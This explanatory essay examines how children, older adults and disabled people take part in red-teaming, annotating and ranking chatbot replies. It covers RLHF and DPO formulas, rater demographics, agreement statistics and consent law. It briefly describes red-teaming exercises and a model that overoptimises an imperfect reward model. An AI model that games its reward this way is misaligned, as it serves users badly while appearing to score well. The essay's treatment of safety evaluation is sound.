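# Children, older adults and disabled people as evaluators of AI harms: consent, validity and what models learn

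## How do people's judgments of harm reach an AI model?

Developers of AI chatbots rely on people to find out which replies do harm. Some people try to provoke bad replies, some label replies as harmful or safe, and some pick the better of two replies. Developers use the results to test or train a model. They seldom ask children, older adults or disabled people to do this work, although these groups use the same chatbots and a reply that is harmless to most readers can injure or mislead them.

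Kim, Tanase and Mallon report a case in *DisaBench* (2026), a test set for disability harms. A blind person asks how to fry an egg, and the model tells them to touch the hot pan to check whether the egg is done. The question is innocent and the reply contains no slur or threat, so a sighted reader working through hundreds of replies could easily take it for a practical tip, while a blind cook has more reason to question it.

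A person's objection to an AI model's output can change the model's behaviour only if it reaches someone who can alter the product or enters the data on which the developer trains the next version. Which of these happens depends largely on the job the person was doing when they objected.

### Provoking, labelling and choosing

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output so that someone can find and fix the fault. It produces a harm report, which contains a prompt, the model's reply, and an account of what could go wrong. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and separate product teams develop the fixes, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The teams may go through several rounds of testing and fixing before a model is released.

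It is less certain that a red-teamer would ever type the egg question. Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as attackers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. But for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts, and concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk tend to leave out the context of use and the particular user. The usual "threat" in this work is someone trying to break the system, which doesn't describe a blind person making breakfast.

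Annotation is labelling or scoring a model's outputs by hand, for example as harmful or safe. Its most common product is a benchmark score. Researchers give each model the same list of prompts, have annotators label the replies, and report the share labelled harmful. This makes models easy to compare, but a benchmark covers only the harms that the people writing the prompts thought of. Red-teamers can find harms they missed, and researchers can then add prompts about those harms to a benchmark. A bad score changes a model only if its developer acts on it.

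Preference data record which of two or more outputs a person chose, or scores from which such choices can be derived. Developers collect them mainly to train models. Paid workers produce much of the data, but Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that chatbots also show ordinary users two replies and ask which is better, or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on this feedback and others use it only to compare models, so a blind user's thumbs-down may or may not affect what a model learns.

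One person can attack a model, compare its replies and rate the result in a single sitting. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. After each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers, at Anthropic, released 38,961 of these attacks as a dataset and used pairs of replies from part of it to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on each worker's own sense of the word, so the scoring model could not learn from the workers about harms they did not recognise.

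### From a choice to a changed model

The standard way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people's recorded preferences favour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that made RLHF famous, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. Developers have since added many stages, but the core is the same.

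First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the language model to copy them, using some 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers questions in roughly the right style.

Next comes the comparison stage. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of four replies contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

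P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will pick A half the time. If A leads by 1 point, the prediction is 73%, and if A leads by 3 points, it is 95%.

Reply A might tell a blind cook to use a timer and a long spatula, while reply B recommends touching the pan. An untrained reward model might score A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, which predicts that only 27% of people would prefer A. If a contractor prefers A, training makes that choice more probable under the reward model by raising A's score relative to B's. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns general tendencies and can score replies that no person has read.

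Only the difference between the scores affects the predictions, so adding ten points to both replies would change nothing. The pairs therefore don't show whether a reply is acceptable in absolute terms. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" reply is often just the better of those on offer. If both replies tell the cook to touch the pan and one is more politely worded, the polite one is chosen and recorded as the good example.

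In the last stage the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all. The algorithm maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how far the new model's replies have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. The penalty is needed because the reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly. A language model trained hard to maximize the reward model's score will produce replies that score well but serve people badly. If the contractors overlooked the danger of the pan and liked the reply's confident tone, this stage will reward confident instructions to touch pans.

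Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), began from the RLHF objective above. For any given reward, that objective has a known best solution: take each reply's probability under the reference model, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The same equation, solved for r, gives the reward as β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes a reply than the reference model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, that extra term cancels:

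P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × [log(new(A)/old(A)) − log(new(B)/old(B))])

Here new(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply A, and old(A) is the probability that the reference copy gives to it. DPO makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the rejected reply less likely. The adjustment is stronger where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. If training has doubled the probability of the spatula reply and halved that of the hot-pan reply, and β is 1, the formula gives an 80% chance that people prefer the spatula reply.

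DPO is much simpler to run than full RLHF, so small projects can use it. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to train text-simplification models on choices made by people with intellectual disabilities. But DPO inherits the formula's assumption that all annotators share one underlying set of preferences, which Liu, Shi and Sun note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The judgments of the minority who know why the pan matters therefore count as noise around everyone else's score.

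Judgments of harm can also reach a model as written rules. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, review methods in which a judge, often another AI model, checks each reply against a list of criteria. The reward is typically a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Some systems apply one fixed set of principles to every prompt, and others generate criteria for each prompt. A judge applying a general rule against physical danger might overlook the hot pan, but a criterion written for blind cooks would catch it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of feedback for training on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

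Lambert observes in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF that much of the "human" feedback now comes from AI models, and nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact mix. People still write the rules, and the models giving feedback learned from earlier human choices. It therefore still matters whose judgment went in, although that is now harder to trace.

### Vulnerable to what?

"Vulnerable" here means facing a raised risk of harm in a particular situation. It does not name a fixed trait of a person. The blind cook is at raised risk from a careless answer about a hot pan, and at no special risk from an answer about the capital of Peru. A better answer removes the danger without changing anything about the cook's eyesight. This fits the social model of disability, which Kim and colleagues adopt: on that view a diagnosis does not disable anyone, and the disabling moment comes from an environment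 that its designers built for other people. (Laws and research-ethics rules use the word in their own ways, which matter for consent.)

An evaluator can be vulnerable to the evaluating task as well as to the model. Red-teamers read a great deal of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that teams need to give them ways to step away and mental health support. Ganguli and colleagues warned their workers about sensitive content and encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate. Spending an afternoon provoking a chatbot into reinforcing anxious thoughts could harm someone with an anxiety disorder more than ordinary use would.

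People can also feel pressure to take part. A pupil whose teacher proposes the study, or a care-home resident whose carer does, may find it hard to say no, even when the task is dull and safe.

A person can face one of these risks without the others, and a protection against one may not reduce another. A blind accessibility consultant might be at risk from the hot-pan advice at home, but untroubled by reading it at work and free to turn the contract down. A 12-year-old in a classroom study could face all of the risks at once. A *vulnerable evaluator* is someone who faces a raised risk from the model, from the work, or from being unable to refuse the work freely. The main groups are children, older adults and disabled people, though no one is a vulnerable evaluator at all times just because of age or diagnosis.

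### Does the label mean anything?

Once a person has called a reply harmful, two properties decide how much the label is worth.

*Construct validity* is whether a rating measures what it is said to measure, in this case harm. A rater who marks a reply as harmful may be reacting to its rudeness or to an unfamiliar word. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they first asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the reply contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. These questions are easier to answer but measure harm less directly, and the hot-pan reply passes both.

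*Reliability* is whether repeating a measurement gives the same answer. A researcher can show one rater the same item twice, which tests self-agreement, or show it to two raters and compare their answers. Reliability does not guarantee validity. If two sighted raters both mark the hot-pan reply as safe, today and again next month, their ratings are reliable but wrong.

The simplest measure of agreement is a percentage. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but two people tossing coins over a pair of replies would agree about 50% of the time, so the bare figure flatters them. Kappa corrects for this:

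kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If we roughly assume that chance would produce 50% agreement, the contractors' 73% gives a kappa of about 0.45.

Suppose two raters each label ten replies:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: harmful** | 2 | 1 |
| **Rater 1: safe** | 1 | 6 |

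The two raters agree on eight of the ten replies, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater labelled three of the ten "harmful". If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "harmful" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both "safe" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

If two raters each mark one reply out of ten as harmful, but choose different ones, they still agree on eight out of ten because both call those eight safe. The agreement expected by chance is 0.82, so kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. When harm is rare, raters can agree on most replies without agreeing on any of the harmful ones.

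Cohen's kappa, the version used here, compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters. It tolerates missing answers and can treat a gap between 1 and 5 on a severity scale as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. It works from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the ten replies in the table, observed disagreement is 0.20. Two labels drawn at random from all twenty would differ with probability 0.44, so alpha is 0.55, close to kappa. A low value of either can mean that the raters were careless, that the instructions were vague, or that the raters know different things about the subject, in this case hot pans.

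## Who rates AI models now, and who is missing?

Blind people can rate an AI model's reply about a hot pan only if the developer has hired them as raters. Published information about raters is patchy. It describes small groups of adults, mostly under 55, and rarely mentions disability.

### What the published surveys show

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper on training a model with people's choices between summaries, argued that as tasks become more complex and open to disagreement, the labellers should include members of the groups the model will affect. Only 21 of the project's labellers answered a survey about themselves.

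Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT answered a demographic survey. About three-quarters of the 19 were under 35, one was between 55 and 64, and none was older. Nine in ten had a degree. The table that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022 covers gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability.

Anthropic did ask its 324 American red-teamers about disability, and 115 answered the survey, which Ganguli and colleagues published. Four reported difficulty with mobility, one with vision, one with cognition and one with self-care. Two chose "other", 106 reported no disability, and nobody reported a hearing difficulty. The red-teamers produced almost 39,000 attacks, and only one of them is known to have had a vision difficulty. There may have been more among the 209 who didn't answer. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not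 check whether the person who reported a vision difficulty found harms that the others missed.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares these surveys with others from the same period, including those for an assistant Anthropic trained in 2022 and for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. The last row describes PRISM's own participants.

| Project | People surveyed | Aged 65 or over | White | Main countries |
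|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 21 | 0% | 43% | US 60% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 19 | 0% | 32% | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | 28 | 0% | 68% | US 100% |
| Anthropic red-teamers, 2022 | 115 | 2% | 82% | US 100% |
| Sparrow, 2022 | 533 | 3% | 81% | UK 100% |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 7% | 65% | US 26%, UK 23% |

PRISM is by far the largest and most varied of these. In late 2023, its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, answered a long survey about their backgrounds and values. Most then chatted with AI models drawn from a set of 21 and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". PRISM includes older adults, but only 106 participants (7%) were 65 or over. Nearly half of all participants lived in Britain or the United States, where that age group makes up close to a fifth of the population. The survey covered age, gender,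 employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and country, but not disability, so researchers cannot use PRISM to find out whether disabled people rate replies differently.

Counting the raters from each group can give a misleading picture of who shaped the data, because a few people often do most of the work. A developer could hire ten older adults and still get almost all of its data from a handful of thirty-year-olds. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, had 56 contractors, and the top five supplied around half of the data. Roughly 50 of Anthropic's red-teamers produced about 80% of the attacks.

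### What companies and researchers disclose now

Companies have since become less open about their raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six model families, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4, for details of how their developers collect human feedback. Only the 2022 papers from OpenAI and Anthropic described the annotators' demographics in any detail. Chalkidis found nothing further about who the annotators were for OpenAI's later models or how the company chose them.

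The other companies disclosed little more. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without publishing the number of annotators or their demographics. Google wrote that it considers gender presentation, age, and racial and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but it is unclear whether these include preference data. Anthropic wrote in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms manage the workers who compare outputs and attack models. Chalkidis found no information about hiring for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

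The companies may employ older or disabled raters, but outsiders cannot check. Chalkidis suggests several reasons for this silence besides commercial secrecy: newer documents focus on new capabilities, the basic method of collecting feedback may have changed little, and AI models now produce much of the training data.

Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution it used to train Claude 3. Chalkidis thinks this principle probably came from an exercise in which about 1,000 American adults helped draft principles for an AI model and asked for AI that adapts to people with disabilities. Such exercises let the public influence a model without rating its replies, though a principle this general could still miss the harm in the hot pan example.

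Academic researchers disclose more than companies do, though they don't always disclose the details that matter here. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. For 90% of the tasks, the papers explained how annotators were recruited, but they gave the annotators' language proficiency for 24% and described any training for 19%. Researchers testing models disclosed less than researchers building datasets. These rates may overstate disclosure across the field, since the search favoured papers that mention annotation prominently.

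Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective topics report background details such as age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation. They don't name disability, so a team could report everything on their list without revealing whether it had consulted any disabled people. They also warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive personal data unnecessarily, which is a fair objection to asking every crowdworker for a diagnosis. A team testing cooking advice could instead ask whether raters use a screen reader, let them decline to answer, and publish only the totals.

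New research still uses data from the people PRISM recruited in 2023. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses their ratings to study models that adapt to individual users. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses them to test training on panels of raters chosen to mirror a population, and notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographics as detailed as PRISM's. Researchers can balance these panels only on characteristics that PRISM recorded, so they could correct a shortage of older people but could not tell how many disabled people were on a panel.

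### How the work shuts people out

Children are missing because of age limits. PRISM's participants had to certify that they were at least 18, and crowdwork platforms generally set the same minimum age. Adults still judge replies intended for children. For example, the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues wrote to illustrate how people used InstructGPT include a request to summarise a text for a second-grader, aged about seven.

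Language and equipment requirements exclude some adults. PRISM required fluent English and a laptop or desktop computer, so a blind person who does everything on a phone could not take part. The English requirement also narrowed the sample geographically. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. Deaf people whose first language is a sign language may also find long written tasks in English harder. Some newer datasets include more languages. In the Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced, 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts.

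The rating interface can be an obstacle. PRISM recorded each slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. A sighted person can still see where the slider is, but a screen-reader user may not be able to tell unless the software announces the position in some other way. InstructGPT's contractors had to compare as many as nine replies at once, which is much harder for someone who hears them one after another or has trouble holding them in memory.

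Slow workers also earn less. Anthropic paid most of its red-teamers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and estimated they could finish at least two sets an hour. At the lower rate, that was $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Someone who needed a full hour for one set, perhaps because they typed with a switch or had to rest between conversations, would have earned $7.50. PRISM set its pay at £9 an hour, but its task took 70 minutes on average, and participants who stopped partway through a stage received nothing for that stage.

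Researchers can recruit fewer older people than planned even when they reserve places for them. PRISM used samples from the research platform Prolific meant to match the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. When a place takes too long to fill, Prolific gives it to someone from a different demographic group. Kirk and colleagues give the over-65s as an example of a group whose places can be hard to fill.

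OpenAI also screened applicants for agreement with its researchers. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and replies for sensitive content, ranked other replies by quality, and compared their answers with each applicant's, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tests. This removes careless applicants, but it can also remove people who notice what the researchers missed. Suppose a test contains 20 replies, and six of them hide an access problem that the researchers overlooked. A blind applicant who flags all six and agrees with the researchers about the rest scores 70% and falls below the cutoff.

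OpenAI partly guarded against this by asking applicants which groups' sensitive speech they felt comfortable identifying. It explained that, for legal reasons, it could not hire contractors on demographic criteria. Anthropic did not screen by agreement for its 2022 assistant, according to Chalkidis, but it selected the most prolific workers, which could disadvantage anyone who works slowly or for short periods. (Some researchers also turn people away for their own protection, which raises separate questions about consent.)

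### Why a representative pool is not enough

Suppose a developer removed all these barriers and built a pool of raters that matched the population exactly. Most individual replies would still not reach anyone from a small group. If a group makes up a share *p* of the pool, and the developer draws *n* raters at random for each reply, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is

P(nobody from the group) = (1 − p)ⁿ

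The table shows the result for a group that makes up 2% of the pool and for one that makes up 16%. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 16% of people worldwide have a significant disability.

| Raters per reply | Replies with nobody from a 2% group | Replies with nobody from a 16% group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 84% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 17% |

The top row shows the usual situation for preference data. Each PRISM participant wrote their own prompts and was the only person to rate the replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompts. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Ten raters are likely to include at least one disabled person, but "disabled" is a broad category, and a deaf rater is no more likely than anyone else to know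 how a blind person fries an egg. To have a 95% chance of including someone from a group that makes up 2% of the population, a developer would need 149 randomly chosen raters per reply.

Random assignment also wastes the knowledge of the people who are in the pool. If 20 of 1,000 raters are blind and each of 1,000 replies goes to three raters, blind raters will supply about 60 of the 3,000 judgments, in proportion to their share of the pool. But if only ten of the replies contain advice that is dangerous to blind people, there is a 55% chance that no blind rater will see any of those ten. Blind raters will spend nearly all their time on replies that don't need their particular knowledge, such as poems and spreadsheets.

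When three people rate each reply and a blind rater sees a dangerous one, the other two raters will usually be sighted. The chance that at least two of the three come from a 2% group is about 0.1%. Even for a 16% group it is only 7%, so a simple majority vote will rarely depend on what members of the group know.

The developer could instead send the ten replies straight to blind raters, which would take only 30 judgments. The developer would need to know which raters are blind and which replies matter to them. Those replies are easy to identify when the user mentions being blind, as in the egg question, and much harder to identify when the user doesn't.

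A representative pool is right for estimating what a whole population thinks, such as whether people want chatbots to take sides in political arguments. Finding a harm that affects few people requires coverage, meaning that someone from the affected group sees the relevant reply. A pool can have coverage without being representative, and vice versa. For example, a panel of 30 blind cooks would be very good at finding bad cooking advice but useless for estimating what the general public thinks.

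Studying disagreement within a group requires even larger samples. If all 106 of PRISM's over-65s had judged the same reply, and half had called it harmful, the margin of error would have been about 10 percentage points either way. If they were split into two groups of 53, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 19 points, so only a very large difference would show up. A researcher would face the same problem when comparing people blind from birth with people who lost their sight at 70, though the two groups may need quite different advice in the kitchen. Researchers can recruit extra members of a small group and give each one less weight when they estimate the views of the whole population.

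Recruiting a wider range of raters isn't always worth the effort. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people to judge each of a large set of everyday scenarios, and all the demographic groups recorded chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. On questions like these, changing the mix of raters may make little difference. The case for including more groups is strongest where recognizing a harm requires knowledge that most raters lack.

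### Looking beyond the crowdwork platforms

Developers who want raters from particular groups will have to look elsewhere, and each source will miss some people. Schools can reach children from many kinds of family, including families that would never answer an advertisement. But schools miss children who are home-educated, excluded or too ill to attend, and a teacher may choose articulate pupils because they are easiest to work with.

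Charities can quickly find people with a specific condition and often know how to make a task accessible. But their contacts are people who have sought help or company. Someone who is gradually losing their hearing at 75 and thinks of this as ordinary ageing is unlikely to belong to a deaf organisation. A charity may also put forward its experienced campaigners, who know the common problems well but may use technology more confidently than most members.

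Employee networks are the most convenient source of disabled evaluators for a technology company, since their members already work there and can talk directly to the engineers. But these members are working adults, usually with good technical skills, and they have to criticise their employer's product. The networks leave out children, retired people and most people with severe intellectual disabilities. A company that relied on its network might learn a lot about screen readers but very little about how a chatbot affects someone with dementia.

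Public red-teaming events are open to people whom no company has selected. At the best-known one, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies in 50-minute sessions. The organisers also brought in community-college students to reach beyond security enthusiasts. Still, participants had to get to Las Vegas, cope with a crowded hall and use a laptop the organisers supplied, which might lack the settings or software a disabled person relies on at home. The attendance figure doesn't show how many participants were disabled or over 65. An online event would spare people the journey and let them use their own equipment, but it would still miss those who are not online or never hear about it.

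## Can vulnerable people consent to this work, and what does it do to them?

A care-home resident could easily join an online red-teaming event, but it may be unclear whether they really agreed to take part. Medical researchers have debated such cases for decades. Their rules suit AI evaluation quite well, but much of this work falls outside them.

### What counts as consent

The *Belmont Report*, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes, is a foundation of American research ethics. A national commission wrote it in 1979, after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis to observe how the disease progressed.

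The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A blind cook hired to rate an AI's replies needs to know that some may be dangerous or insulting, and what the developer will do with the ratings. Whoever explains this must adapt the explanation to the listener and check that the listener has understood it. Consent must also be free of pressure, which a teacher, carer or close relative can exert without making a threat. The report warns that a payment most people could freely refuse may unduly influence someone who is especially vulnerable.

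The commission understood respect for persons to involve two duties that can conflict. Researchers should let people make their own choices, and should protect those who cannot fully do so, "even to the point of excluding them" from activities that may harm them. Someone who cannot give consent can still refuse, and researchers should honour the refusal unless the study offers a treatment the person cannot get elsewhere. Rating a chatbot is not a treatment, so if a person with dementia pushes the laptop away, the session should end even if a guardian has signed a consent form.

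The commission also wanted researchers to recruit adults before children, and less burdened people before those in institutions, unless the research concerns the group's own condition. By that standard, it is fair to ask blind people to check advice for blind cooks, but unfair to recruit care-home residents for upsetting general labelling work just because they live in one building and have free time.

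In its 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, the World Medical Association gives more emphasis to the harms of leaving people out. It tells researchers to weigh these against the harms of inclusion, and describes vulnerability as something that can change with circumstances. The code would apply to AI developers mostly by analogy, since few chatbot tests are medical research.

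### Permission and assent

For children, agreement has two parts, permission from a parent or guardian and assent from the child. Under the HHS regulations on research with children (45 CFR 46, Subpart D), a child who merely fails to object has not assented. Sitting through a chatbot study because the whole class is doing it is therefore not assent.

An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, decides whether the children in a study are mature enough for researchers to ask them. It can waive assent for those who are not. It can also waive parental permission where asking a parent would not protect the child, as with neglected or abused children, if the researchers put some other protection in place. Otherwise the conditions depend on the risk:

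| Risk to the child | What else the study needs | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|
| No more than minimal | Nothing beyond assent and permission | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal, but the child may benefit directly | A benefit that justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
| Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | Vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition, from experiences like those the child already has | Normally both parents |
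| Anything else | A serious problem affecting children, and approval by the US health secretary after expert advice and public comment | Normally both parents |

Minimal risk means, roughly, the risk of everyday life or a routine check-up. Choosing the clearer of two explanations of photosynthesis would qualify. Trying to make a chatbot encourage an eating disorder probably would not, and it offers the child no direct benefit. A healthy 12-year-old has no condition for the study to investigate, so could take part only with the health secretary's approval. A teenager with an eating disorder could in principle fit the third row, but only if the board believed that the risk was just slightly above minimal, which is hardest to justify for a teenager who already has the disorder.

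Testing whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material is for authorised adults only, because creating or possessing such material is a crime even for testers. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, explains in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that companies often have to test lawful substitutes instead.

These rules protect children from research, but Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives any child who can form views the right to express them in all matters affecting the child, and requires adults to give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. A chatbot that millions of children use is plausibly such a matter. But Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, and researchers can hear children's views without exposing them to anything new, for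 example by asking them to describe a chatbot reply that has already upset them.

*Extending the Child-Centered Ethics Framework* (Sharma, Babai and colleagues, 2026) looked back on twelve technology projects with children aged 2 to 18 and concluded that consent and assent are continuous processes. A signature at the start is not enough, because a child who is keen at first may be bored or frightened two days later. Adults also control almost all access to children. In one of the projects, on tablet games for children with multiple disabilities, parents often interpreted between the child and the researchers. Some of the children could not have taken part without this help, but it meant that the person who had given permission was also the person reporting whether the child wanted to stop.

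### Adults who need help to decide

Most disabled adults can consent in the ordinary way. A deaf person may need an interpreter, and a blind person may need a form that works with a screen reader, but neither needs someone else to decide for them. Consent is a harder question for people with dementia, intellectual disability or severe mental illness.

Article 12 of the UN disability convention recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make decisions that count in law. Mental capacity is skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with circumstances. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argued that a lack of mental capacity, real or perceived, never justifies taking away legal capacity. It rejected three common grounds for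 doing so: a diagnosis, a decision that looks unwise, and an inability to understand or weigh the relevant information.

The last ground is awkward for researchers because the Belmont commission told them to check comprehension. The two positions are easier to reconcile if researchers respond to a failed check by explaining better instead of rejecting the person. A researcher could replace a four-page form with one plain page, run a practice round with two real replies, and invite the person to bring a friend. Someone who forgets the agreement overnight can consent again at each session. Researchers need arrangements like these whenever they collect preferences from people who find long documents hard, such as the people with intellectual disabilities whose choices Gao and colleagues used for training.

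All of this is supported decision-making, in which the person still decides. The committee wants governments to abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, usually according to what they think is best for the person. If nobody can establish what an adult wants even after serious effort, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of that adult's will and preferences.

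Lawyers still dispute this, particularly for people whose wishes are unclear or who may be under someone's influence, and practice lags well behind. The committee noted in its observations on Kiribati, collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), that families and others were making decisions for disabled people because no system of support existed. The dispute matters less for chatbot studies than for surgery, because researchers can choose not to enrol someone whose wishes nobody can establish. The committee's argument matters more for people who could decide with help, but whom researchers leave out because the help takes time to arrange. The committee also insists on a right to take risks and make mistakes. On that view, researchers should tell disabled adults that the work might upset them, but the risk of upset is a poor reason to turn them away.

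Both conventions bind governments, not companies, and the United States has ratified neither.

### Work that no ethics board reviews

The HHS rules on children cover research that the department conducts or supports. If a university team with HHS money wants 14-year-olds to rate chatbot replies, it must go to a review board, because the exemption that spares many surveys of adults from the full rules doesn't extend to surveys and interviews with children. A company that collects the same ratings with its own money, to improve its own product, is not covered by these rules.

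Paid annotation can also go without ethics review because it may not count as research. The Belmont commission defined research as activity that aims at generalizable knowledge, and paid annotation usually aims at a better product. Some projects aim at both, as Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming did. The commission advised that any element of research in a mixed project should trigger review, but a company doesn't have to follow that advice unless a law or contract requires it. Employment and privacy law still apply to annotators, but neither normally requires an independent board to assess beforehand whether the task could hurt them.

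Feedback from ordinary users is even further removed from review. A 15-year-old is too young for most crowdwork but evaluates a model by pressing thumbs-down on a homework answer. If the company trains on that feedback, it uses the child's judgment with no assent beyond whatever terms the family accepted when it opened the account. User feedback is thus the easiest way for children's judgments to reach a model, and it doesn't require anyone to ask the child.

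Even a perfect consent form leaves open what evaluators get in return. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They ask whether the public at such events is there to be protected or to be used as a resource. Participants could evaluate only systems that companies had already built and had no direct say in those still under development. The Belmont commission thought it unjust to place the burdens of research on groups unlikely to benefit from it. A developer that collects 200 harm reports from disabled testers and fixes none of the faults has treated those testers unfairly, even if they all signed willingly.

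### Taking a judgment back

Participants in research can normally withdraw at any time. Withdrawing from a blood-pressure study is fairly simple. The person stops coming, and the researchers may delete the records. An evaluator can also stop rating, and a developer can delete the ratings from its database. But once a reward model has learned from a rating, and a language model has learned from the reward model, deleting the rating changes neither model. The developer would have to retrain them without the rating, which is expensive, or try to remove its influence approximately, which is hard to verify.

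Ratings can also be reused long after they are collected. Few of the people who rated replies for PRISM in 2023 could have foreseen the studies that reused their ratings three years later. A child who rates replies at nine won't be asked for their own legal consent until adulthood, and by then the developer may have retired the model and trained three successors on its outputs.

How much this matters depends on what the person provided. A record that someone preferred reply A to reply B reveals little about them, and one such record among hundreds of thousands has almost no effect on the model. A red-teaming transcript can reveal a great deal, because people often base their attacks on things that happened to them. It might describe a carer's cruelty or a diagnosis the person has told nobody about. Researchers who plan to publish transcripts should ask for permission to do so separately from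 permission to use ratings.

An honest consent form would tell evaluators which uses the developer has planned, whether other organisations will receive the data, and the date after which withdrawing will no longer affect training. If it promised that they could withdraw "at any time", it would explain what that covers.

### Twenty people who tested a stereotype about themselves

Consent requires information about risk, but little is available. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on how the work affects people psychologically. The most detailed evidence on people who test a model for prejudice against their own group comes from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study by Kim, Lim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university.

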